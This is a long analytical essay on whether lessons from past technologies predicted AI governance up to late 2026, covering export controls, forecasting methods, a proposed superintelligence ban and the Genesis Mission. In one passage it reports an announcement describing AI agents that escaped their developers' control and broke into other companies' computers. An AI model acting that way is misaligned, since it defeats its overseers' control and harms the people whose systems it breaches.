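# How lessons from past technologies have fared against AI governance since 2017

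## What did the early case studies say would happen with AI?

AI governance covers the laws, treaties, company policies and shared expectations that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the early research on it drew on history. In a technology case study, the author describes how governments, companies and scientists dealt with an older technology, then uses that account to reason about AI. The older technology, or an episode in its history, is the precedent. Nuclear weapons are the most familiar precedent, but researchers have also studied aircraft, satellites, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

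A lesson is a general claim that an author draws from a precedent and applies to AI. It can be a forecast ("governments will restrict exports of AI"), a prescription ("governments should fund safety research") or a warning ("without safety research there will be accidents"). Authors often mix the three in a single paragraph. The difference matters when someone checks the lessons years later, because a government ignoring a prescription doesn't show that the prescription was wrong.

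Demand for case studies of past technologies rose around 2017. That April, the Pentagon set up Project Maven to bring machine learning into military work, beginning with the analysis of drone video. In July, the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Vladimir Putin said the same year that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was still quoting him in June 2018. By the end of 2018, more than two dozen countries had national AI strategies. Officials had to fund and regulate a technology with little political history. Jade Leung, in her Oxford doctoral thesis *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), wrote that she turned to history because the case of AI alone offered too little evidence for meaningful analysis.

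### Four technologies, three goals, five lessons

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, published in July 2017, set the pattern for the early case studies. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote it for Harvard's Belfer Center at the request of Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They chose four precedents for AI: nuclear technology, aerospace, cyber (the use of computers and networks for spying and attack) and biotechnology. All four are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and each had forced the US government to decide how much to build, share and forbid.

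Allen and Chan scored the US government's management of each of the four technologies against three goals: preserving American technological leadership, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and mitigating catastrophic risk. These goals conflict. Letting companies sell freely abroad supports commerce, but the country may lose its lead as a result. Classifying everything may preserve that lead for a while and stifle the industry.

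A good score on such a scorecard is evidence about past American policy, but applying it to AI requires a further argument. Governments have had some success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be counted. That record helps an official working on AI only if AI also depends on something scarce and countable.

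Allen and Chan drew five lessons from the four cases. The first was a forecast that radical technology change begets radical government policy ideas. They expected governments to consider extraordinary measures in response to AI, perhaps as radical as those of the early nuclear decades, and expected some governments to enact them. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority.

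Allen and Chan's next lesson was that arms races are sometimes unavoidable but can still be managed. Their precedent was the treaty major powers signed at The Hague in 1899, which banned military use of aircraft. *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes* (Simonite, 2017) recounts that the signatories let the ban lapse after five years, and aircraft were soon killing people in the First World War. "Some technologies are so powerful as to be irresistible," Allen told Simonite, adding that militaries around the world had come to see AI that way. He and Chan therefore thought that wider military use of AI probably could not be prevented. They dismissed outright bans as unrealistic and recommended the more modest aim of managing the technology safely.

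The other three lessons are mostly advice. One is that government must both promote and restrain commercial activity. As a warning, they cited the Nene, a Rolls-Royce jet engine that Britain sold to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Soviet engineers copied it, and the copies powered the fighters that American pilots faced in the Korean War. Government must also, they wrote, set formal goals for a technology's safety and fund them. They based this advice on the claim that in all four cases safety improved once the government had created organisations responsible for it and given them staff, money and authority. The last lesson is that the national interest of the United States shifts as a technology changes. Biological weapons became cheaper and simpler to make, which was against the interests of a country that already had nuclear weapons, and the United States moved from developing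 them to renouncing them.

Allen and Chan expected private companies to lead in AI, even though governments had paid for and directed the early work on nuclear weapons and aerospace, the first two technologies on their list. Much of their advice concerns how a government should deal with research that it neither owns nor directs. Their lesson about radical policy leaves room for officials to consider a government takeover, but they did not predict one.

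CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to nuclear weapons, and looks to the industrial revolutions for precedent. Countries don't negotiate treaties to limit electricity. If that comparison is the better one, much of what diplomats learned from nuclear weapons has little application to AI, at least until someone identifies a particular use or ingredient of AI that a treaty could cover. The early conclusions depended heavily on the choice of precedent, which authors in 2017 mostly made by judgement.

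### Leung's model of states, firms and researchers

Leung tried to choose her cases by rule. She defined "strategic general purpose technologies" as those that are used across much of the economy, can deliver vast economic value and substantially affect national security, and therefore matter to states, firms and researchers. She then rated seven candidates on economic value, security relevance and breadth of use. Biotechnology and cryptography scored high on all three. Aerospace scored high on the first two and moderate on breadth. She excluded nuclear technology because its uses are narrow, so the most systematic of the early studies leaves out the AI debate's favourite precedent. She also excluded microprocessors, rating their security relevance "low", which looks odd now that advanced chips are the main target of American export controls on AI.

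All three of Leung's cases are American. She chose them because the United States led in most critical technologies for much of the twentieth century and its industries have had time to mature. Studying one country makes the cases easier to compare, but the study provides little evidence about how China or the European Union would behave.

The model divides a technology's life cycle into three phases. In the phase of emergence and promise, scientists make the basic discoveries and the state pays for most of the work, because private investors find it too uncertain. In the phase of commercialisation and proliferation, companies see a chance to profit and take over the funding, the market becomes global, and armed forces start looking for uses. In the phase of consolidation and contestation, a few large firms dominate and their conflicts with the state sharpen, typically after a sudden event,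 such as a conspicuous accident or misuse, frightens the public. For aerospace, Leung dated the phases to 1957 to 1991, 1992 to 2000, and 2001 onwards. She judged that AI had been in the commercial phase since 2013, so her predictions concern what happens as it leaves that phase.

The actors' goals stay fixed throughout. The state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's risks, firms want profit, and researchers want to do research. Their means of pursuing these goals change as funding and the capacity to innovate move from the state and universities to companies. Only the state can make law, and it uses this power more as the industry grows. Leung used this account to derive a set of shared interests and conflicts between each pair of actors, then checked whether each one grew or faded as expected in the three histories.

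| Expected trend as the technology matures | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| State depends more on commercial technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State does more to stop firms spreading the technology abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firms face more public backlash for selling to the state | Did not arise | Did not arise | Yes |
| State support matters less to researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
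| State does more to stop researchers spreading knowledge | Did not arise | Yes | Yes |
| Company support matters more to researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers clash more with firms over ethics | Did not arise | Yes | Did not arise |

Four of the seven trends appeared in all three cases. The two about public and ethical objections appeared in one case each, and Leung called the evidence for them weak. There is also reason for caution about the good fit of the other trends, because she built the model from existing literature and "general intuition" and then refined it somewhat in light of the same case studies she used to test it. AI is the first case from outside that set.

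Leung used three factors to explain where the cases departed from the model. The first is whether a technology began in defence, as satellites did, or in civilian science, as biotechnology did. A state that starts with military aims worries about security from the outset. The second is how much an industry depends on the state as a customer. Nearly all aerospace firms survive on government contracts, so the state had more power over them than the model implied. The third is how exposed companies are to public opinion. Apple and Google, which sell to ordinary consumers, publicly refused to hand user data to the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, while less visible infrastructure operators cooperated.

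Her best-known prediction is that the state would use export controls, which are legal limits on selling or sending goods, software or knowledge abroad, to constrain AI firms and researchers. Of her predictions, this one has the strongest support in her cases, since the US government had tightened export controls on satellites, encryption products and materials for biological research. An early sign in AI was a Commerce Department notice of November 2018 that opened a review of possible controls. She did not expect the controls to work especially well. Export controls had done little to stop the spread of cryptography, so she thought they would be of limited use for AI too, especially for software, and that companies and scientists would resist them.

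Leung also predicted that AI firms would split into those willing and those unwilling to work with the state on defence and security. Commentators at the time often cited the quarrel between Silicon Valley and Washington as a reason to expect more refusals. Google had announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, after more than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Leung pointed to the firms that were quietly signing contracts, among them Booz Allen Hamilton, Raytheon and the young company Anduril. She thought the willing firms would be less visible to the public and would often have a history of defence work. Her model had done badly in the two rows on public and ethical objections, and she arrived at this prediction by asking why most firms in her cases had faced no backlash.

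Finally, she predicted that AI researchers would lose influence over time. She reasoned that scientists become less independent of companies as those companies fund more of the research, and that the state may add visa restrictions and controls on sharing knowledge. She acknowledged that Project Maven was a real victory for employees but suggested that it might prove an anomaly. Despite staff protests, Amazon had kept selling facial recognition to government customers, and Microsoft had kept its contracts with the immigration authorities.

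Leung called these predictions conservative by design, since they only extend past patterns. She said AI might depart from them if companies became more powerful than any in her cases, if rivalry with China let the government mobilise the industry far more effectively than she predicted, or if the research community proved unusually organised and politically effective. These cautions are fair, but they point in opposite directions, so a reader could use one of them to defend the model against almost any outcome.

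### Expectations from other authors

Several other expectations are also worth testing because influential people held them, though most had less research behind them and some came years later.

The boldest forecast was that the American government would take over the development of the most advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted this in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He compared the situation to the Second World War and Covid, when the United States had seemed slow to react and then mobilised suddenly. He left open how the takeover would happen but expressed little doubt that "one way or another" the government would be in charge within a few years. Others recommended that it take this role. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) records that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress,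 formally called for a "Manhattan Project", after the programme that built the atomic bomb, to develop AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

Hopes for arms control on the nuclear model were more guarded. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Maas argued from nuclear history that institutions built around a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave, can slow the spread of a weapon, and that organised communities of experts can help produce agreements. He presented these as possibilities. He also expected many military AI systems to remain prone to accidents, whatever assurances governments gave about human control. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue that states restrain a weapon when they think its horror or destabilising effects outweigh its military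 value and an agreement is feasible in practice.

The most prominent backer of an international agency was a company, OpenAI. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by the firm's leaders, said the world was "likely to eventually need something like an IAEA". The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. OpenAI proposed that a comparable body should inspect and audit any AI effort above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict its deployment. The post was recommending a policy as well as forecasting a need for it, and the words "likely" and "eventually" make the forecast hard to disprove. It also suggested a government-led project that existing AI efforts might join, as one of two ways to coordinate the leading developers.

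Norms came up more often as a question from officials than as a forecast. In 2019 Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, who jointly chaired the US National Security Commission on AI, invited essays on which international AI norms the United States should lead in developing, and whether mechanisms could be created to enforce them. *AI for Peace* (Roberts 2019) based its answer on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Cyberspace offers a closer precedent in form. By 2015 government experts meeting at the United Nations had agreed on voluntary norms for how states should behave there, without a treaty or inspectors, and one might expect the same for AI.

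Finally, there was the hope that scientists would restrain themselves. In 1975, after voluntarily pausing some of their experiments, molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and worked out safety rules for genetic engineering. AI researchers met at the same place in January 2017 and produced the Asilomar AI Principles, under which developers should attend to safety, avoid an arms race and work for the common good. Leung counted 1,273 AI researchers among the signatories, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. They made a loosely worded commitment, but it is harder to know whether they also expected it to govern the industry.

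These expectations cannot all come true. If researchers lose influence, as Leung predicted, then the Asilomar hope and Maas's expectations for expert communities are both less likely to be met. Aschenbrenner expected government to be in charge, which is hard to reconcile with the company-led industry that Allen and Chan expected. The table stays close to the authors' own wording, and its last column marks claims that no author clearly asserted.

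| Claim | Held by | Main precedent | Kind and firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical technology change begets radical government policy ideas; some governments will enact extraordinary measures | Allen and Chan | Early nuclear decades | Forecast, firm; "perhaps" on how radical |
| Arms races are sometimes unavoidable but manageable; preventing wider military use of AI is likely impossible | Allen and Chan | 1899 ban on military aircraft | Forecast, fairly firm, with advice attached |
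| Government must both promote and restrain commercial activity | Allen and Chan | Sale of the Nene jet engine | Prescription |
| Government must formalise goals for technology safety and provide adequate resources | Allen and Chan | All four cases | Prescription, resting on a historical claim |
| As technology changes, so does the US national interest | Allen and Chan | Renunciation of biological weapons | General claim, used as advice |
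| Private companies will lead AI development | Allen and Chan | None; a contrast with nuclear technology | Working expectation |
| The state will use tools such as export controls to constrain AI firms and researchers | Leung | Satellites, encryption, biological materials | Forecast, firm on use, doubtful on effect |
| AI firms will split into those willing and those unwilling to cooperate with the state | Leung | Cryptography and aerospace firms | Forecast, fairly firm |
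| AI researchers will become less influential over time | Leung | Biotechnology and cryptography | Forecast, with a stated exception |
| The US government will be at the helm of the most advanced AI | Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* | Second World War, Covid | Forecast, very firm |
| The United States should establish a Manhattan Project for AGI | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Manhattan Project | Formal recommendation |
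| Norms and expert communities can slow the spread of military AI and help bring about arms control | Maas | Nuclear arms control | Claim about what is possible |
| The world is likely to eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence | OpenAI | International Atomic Energy Agency | Prescription, hedged and undated |
| The United States should lead in developing international norms for AI | Raised by the National Security Commission on AI, taken up by Roberts | Atoms for Peace; cyber norms as the closer parallel | Open question more than forecast |
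| Researchers can steer AI towards safe and beneficial uses through shared principles | Implied by the Asilomar AI Principles | 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering | Aspiration |

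## How can a lesson from history be marked right or wrong?

Most of the claims in that table can't be graded as worded. Allen and Chan expected extraordinary policy measures but gave no year and didn't say what makes a measure extraordinary. Someone has to restate such claims so that events could contradict them.

People who score political forecasts face the same problem. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s and later compared them with what happened. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) complained that prominent pundits sound daring but leave out the conditions, time frame and likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. Forecasting tournaments require people to give explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes within a set period. Allen, Chan and Leung were not writing for a tournament and left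 out much of this detail, so a grader has to supply it afterwards.

### From a published sentence to a grade

The first step is to restate the lesson as a claim about who does what by when. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses a "clairvoyance test" for this, which requires that someone who could see the future could tell whether the claim came true without asking what it means.

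Many old forecasts are too vague to be marked right or wrong. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives examples of both clear and vague forecasts. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be checked against measurements. A 1964 forecast expected a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, but the decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Words for likelihood are also vague. When a forecasting workshop asked participants what probability they would put on a "fair chance", their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*.

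A missing date also makes a forecast easier to satisfy. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening in every period, independently of the other periods, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63.4% over a century. If the yearly chance of some radical AI law were 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance would be about 37% over nine years and 92% over fifty. The only fix available for an undated lesson is the crude one of counting what had happened by December 2026, without marking the lesson as failed just because nothing has happened yet.

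Next, decide whether the lesson is a forecast, a prescription or a warning, because each needs different evidence.

| Kind | Held | Failed | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The event happened | The deadline passed without it, or events clearly went the other way | The event has not happened, but the author set no deadline or the deadline lies ahead |
| Prescription | Someone followed the advice and got the promised result | Someone followed it and did not get the result | Nobody followed it |
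| Warning | Someone ignored it and the harm came | Someone ignored it and the harm stayed away long enough to count | People took the precaution, or the danger has not had time to appear |

A lesson has held in part if one piece of it came true and another didn't, or if it came true only on a generous reading.

A lot of advice goes ungraded under the prescription row. If Congress never sets up the Manhattan Project that its advisory commission recommended, nobody learns whether the project would have worked. But prescriptions often rest on a historical claim that readers can check separately, as Allen and Chan's advice on funding safety does.

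The next step is to write down what would count for and against the lesson, using the author's own precedent as the standard wherever possible. The test should cover the author's reason as well as the prediction. For example, someone might predict that a government will restrict AI exports to keep them from a military rival, as it once did with satellites. If the government later restricts them to ease a shortage at home, the prediction is correct but gives little support to the satellite precedent.

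A correct forecast also has to beat what someone who knew no history would have predicted. Open Philanthropy points out that a forecaster can build a good record by predicting only easy things, such as that the world population will be above five billion in ten years. In his earlier work, Tetlock compared experts with base-rate extrapolation, which assumes that things will keep changing about as often as they have in the past. The experts had trouble beating it on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Most lessons for AI governance are about changes of policy, so this result is discouraging for them.

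The longer-range results are slightly more encouraging. Tetlock and colleagues reviewed forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders. The evidence is weak because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, but it suggests that knowing a subject can help people forecast decades ahead, at least in some subjects.

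The last step is to grade the lesson. "Failed" means that events went against the claim, which can happen even when the author reasoned well. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* describes a forecast that gave a law a 25% chance of being upheld. When the law was upheld, the journalist David Leonhardt called the forecast wrong, but things with a 25% chance happen fairly often.

### Allen and Chan's first lesson

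Allen and Chan's first lesson, about radical policy ideas, contains two forecasts: governments will consider extraordinary measures in response to AI, and some will enact them.

The forecast that governments will "consider" such measures was almost certain to come true. It would be false only if no official anywhere had considered a drastic measure on AI in nine years. Legislators introduce drastic bills on most subjects, so the simple expectation is correct here too.

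The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, is a very clear case of consideration. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would have to submit their plans to the department in advance and get its approval before releasing a system to the public.

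The bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a commentary hostile to the bill, notes that the sponsors say today's models can automate such research. If the sponsors are right, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already have.

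The Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence is radical even by the standard of the early nuclear decades. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar liken its maximum sentence of 20 years in prison to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill and says it "clearly goes too far", even though he is a critic of the AI industry and urged the Senate to create an AI agency in 2023.

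There have been other such proposals. In March 2026 Sanders introduced *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a Senate bill that would halt building until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Republican senator Josh Hawley had already proposed compulsory federal testing of the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that refused.

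The part worth testing is "Some will enact them." That prediction was right if, by December 2026, at least one national government had put into force a measure on AI comparable in reach to those of the early nuclear decades. A state takeover of leading AI companies would count, as would a legal ban on a whole line of research or the transfer of control to an international body, but a bill, a speech or a commission's recommendation would not. This is a high bar, and Allen and Chan wrote that the measures would "perhaps" be as radical as the nuclear ones, so a more generous grader could accept anything well outside the normal treatment of a commercial technology.

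The Sanders and Casar bill is not law. In the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had so far done little to restrain the industry. The same week, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Of the measures in force, the American export controls on advanced chips have the strongest case for being called extraordinary. The government has kept adding to them, and CNAS describes an interim Commerce Department rule on Chinese companies' remote access to computing equipment. But Leung predicted controls on AI precisely because they were already an established American habit. It would be odd to count the same controls as both the routine measure she predicted and the extraordinary one Allen and Chan predicted.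 The European Union's AI Act is also law and is broad, but Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that it draws on the methods of product safety law, which are hardly new.

Neither measure meets the strict standard, though the chip controls might meet the lenient one. Allen and Chan set no deadline, so their forecast about enactment has not failed, and one clear case from any government would confirm it. The lesson as a whole has partly held, mostly in the half that was very unlikely to fail.

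If Congress did pass the ban, the lesson from history would have been only partly right. The Belfer Center's summary of Allen and Chan's report bases the lesson on AI's revolutionary implications for national security. The announcement from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, mostly gives a different reason. It describes AI systems that escaped their developers' control and broke into other companies' computers, including an episode at OpenAI that involved more than 1,000 AI agents. People feared atomic bombs for many reasons, but not because the bombs might act on their own.

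A narrow defeat should not count as a success either. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed only at AI that builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. If it fell a few votes short, defenders of the lesson might say they had almost been right. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts did use near misses this way to protect their forecasts from refutation. They may sometimes be right, since history could have gone otherwise, but a grader who accepts near misses for favoured lessons will never mark one wrong.

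### Hindsight and the choice of claims

These rules still leave the grader a good deal of discretion. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the ideal test as posing questions about the future, collecting predictions and scoring them as events unfold. But anyone who grades the 2017 lessons in 2026 writes the questions already knowing the answers. Even an honest grader could easily set the threshold for "extraordinary" just above or just below the chip controls. Publishing the threshold next to the grade at least lets readers adjust it and see what changes.

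What an author published at the time should outweigh any later account of what the author meant, because authors' memories are unreliable. Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on Tetlock's book of the same name, records that many experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they really had.

Choosing which claims to grade can matter as much as grading them. Open Philanthropy found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes, with believers listing predictions that look prescient and sceptics listing failures. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a comment on the work of Tetlock and colleagues, praises them for assessing a whole set of forecasts instead of "cherry picking". Grading the full list of early claims, including the dull ones, gives some protection against selective choice. But the list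 still favours claims that became well known, and bold claims probably attract more attention than cautious ones, so a count of failures among them would be weak evidence about case studies in general.

### Do analogies have to predict anything?

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, gives a reason to doubt that marking lessons right or wrong reflects the purpose of case studies. She reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She argues that their authors use the comparison in ways that don't need close similarity, although critics often dismiss such work because the two technologies are so different.

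The nuclear comparison supplies concepts for AI governance. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea that rival states could deter each other from a dash for superintelligence by threatening the infrastructure it needs. The comparison also offers cautions, such as the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American plan for international control, which it saw as a way to cement American dominance. Bold options become easier to discuss because serious people once backed something that drastic. Even the differences can be useful, since it helps to learn why nuclear inspections would not work for software.

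Hatz also offers a milder version of Allen and Chan's first lesson. She writes that new technologies can open brief windows in which ambitious proposals become politically viable, even if most of them fail. Under that version, the Sanders and Casar bill could fail in committee and still support the lesson. This may well be the better reading of nuclear history, but it is much easier to satisfy than "some will enact", the stronger claim that Allen and Chan published.

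Hatz is right about these uses, and a study that only supplies a vocabulary should not be marked right or wrong. But a statement that something will happen is a forecast, and the study's other merits don't change whether it came true. Many of the cautions can also be tested. The one from the Baruch Plan implies that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. A government could test this by proposing such an agreement.

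## Did governments lead AI development, as they led nuclear and aerospace technology?

The answer depends on what "lead" means. A government can own the work, as the United States owned the atomic bomb programme. It can steer private companies by being their main funder and customer, as the US government did with makers of military aircraft. Or it can leave ownership and funding to companies but set the terms on which they release what they build.

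### How the older forms of leadership worked

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942. The project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, perhaps $35 billion at today's prices, and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went on factories to produce enriched uranium and plutonium. Private companies did much of the work, but the government kept control. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, while the government owned the reactors and the plutonium, decided what to make, and could order the work to stop.

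Aircraft makers, by contrast, had their own shareholders and made profits. The government had power over them because it was almost the only buyer. A company that designs a fighter has one customer at home and needs that customer's permission to sell abroad. The armed forces wrote the specifications, paid for much of the development before anything flew, and could inspect a contractor's costs. A firm that lost a large contract still had to pay for engineers and machine tools suited to little else.

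This gave the Pentagon influence over the structure of the whole industry. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told executives at a dinner that shrinking budgets would not keep all their companies in business, and a wave of mergers followed. When Lockheed Martin tried to buy Northrop Grumman a few years later, the government opposed the deal and Lockheed gave up. The government had less influence over airliners, because Boeing could sell those to airlines.

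Governments set the terms for genetically modified crops without owning or funding the technology. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, recounts that governments in the 1990s decided which organisms could enter the food system, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand, but did not build rival research programmes.

### Who pays for AI

Allen and Chan put the US government's unclassified spending on AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015. In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total up to $740 billion, roughly twenty times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project.

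The ratio of $740 billion to $1.1 billion means very little because the two figures measure different kinds of spending. The $1.1 billion is a federal research budget, which pays for salaries, grants and experiments. The $740 billion is planned capital spending by companies, mainly on data centres and chips that will last for years, and most of that equipment serves paying customers. Amazon's figure also covers warehouses. The federal figure leaves out classified work and is eleven years older. The company plans still show who owns the computers on which people train and run AI, and a government that wanted to own frontier AI would have to buy, build or seize something on that scale.

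Counting models avoids the accounting problem. Kim cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024 came from industry.

Kim explains this by comparing AI with the internet. The Defense Department paid for the early internet while private investors waited to see whether it had commercial value, so the state designed the basic protocols. With modern AI, companies saw the commercial value early. They already had the data and programmers, and later had the computing power too. This explanation seems right about today's large models, but it understates the state's earlier role. Leung dated AI's emergence phase, in which the state pays for most of the research, from 1956 to 2012. Governments therefore helped create the science that companies later used to build expensive systems.

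### The state project returns

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the leading companies might work with the state much as defence contractors do.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, though the details look more like an aerospace programme. The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and money to pay for them, but did not name a sum. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others. Congress had set up no such programme by December 2026, so the advice remains untested.

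The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a national AI project that the US government has started. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025, according to NASA. *White House Orders AI for Science* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, calling it the "largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since the Apollo program". The order required the Energy Department to build a platform where agencies, laboratories and companies can use government data to make AI models and agents for science. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade.

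The headline budget is large for a science programme. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) refers to federal commitments from more than 15 agencies. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, lists some of the sums that officials gave at the launch:

| Source | Amount | Period or form |
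|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Over $250 million | Research awards |
| Defense Department | Over $200 million | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Defense Department | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal year 2027 |
| NASA | Over $100 million | Next few years, an estimate |
| Members of the Genesis consortium | Over $800 million | May include contributions in kind |

The federal items in that list total about $1.85 billion, well below the headline figure, and most of that money was for the following year. The consortium's share includes $40 million of AI tokens and cloud credits donated by Google. Lockheed did not have to donate aircraft to the Pentagon, and a government that accepts free computing from Google has less hold over the company than it had over aircraft makers.

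Most of the research money goes to scientists who use AI. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) covers 278 awards, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The largest provides $60 million over three years to make nuclear plants faster to deliver and cheaper to run. "Industry partners" give the researchers access to advanced AI models. Even the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, a descendant of the Manhattan Project, takes part by using AI to speed up the design and testing of weapon components.

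In October the Department of Energy added more Genesis Mission awards, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The new second-phase awards total $159 million, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

It is less clear how much of this money is additional. In April the administration asked Congress to cut the Energy Department's Office of Science by 13%, or $1.1 billion, according to Zhang's *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (2026). The office of Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, was later reported to be diverting other research funds to it, which Gil disputes. In June a congressional committee said it supported the mission but wanted more detail on costs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).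 Apollo's backers also had fights over money, but they weren't proposing to shrink NASA at the time.

Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", announced on 4 October 2026, is much less like a state project than Genesis, though its name sounds more like one. It is a task force under both Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, and he said the task force would reach out to AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026; Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director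 Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Its announced job is to consult people, so its budget is for meetings and staff, and it doesn't need to train any models.

Public ownership of AI companies became a subject of debate in 2026. In June Trump said he was open to the government taking part-ownership of them, an idea Bernie Sanders had also proposed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The idea was still being debated in November (Kyrylenko, 2026, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*). A 5% shareholder collects dividends but doesn't decide what the laboratory works on, so even if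 the plan went through, the government would have far less control than it had at Hanford.

Adam Thierer argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control or state ownership, which he opposes. If he is right about the pattern, such calls are weak evidence that a government takeover of AI is coming, because people also made them about technologies that stayed private.

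### China's state does more, but companies still build the models

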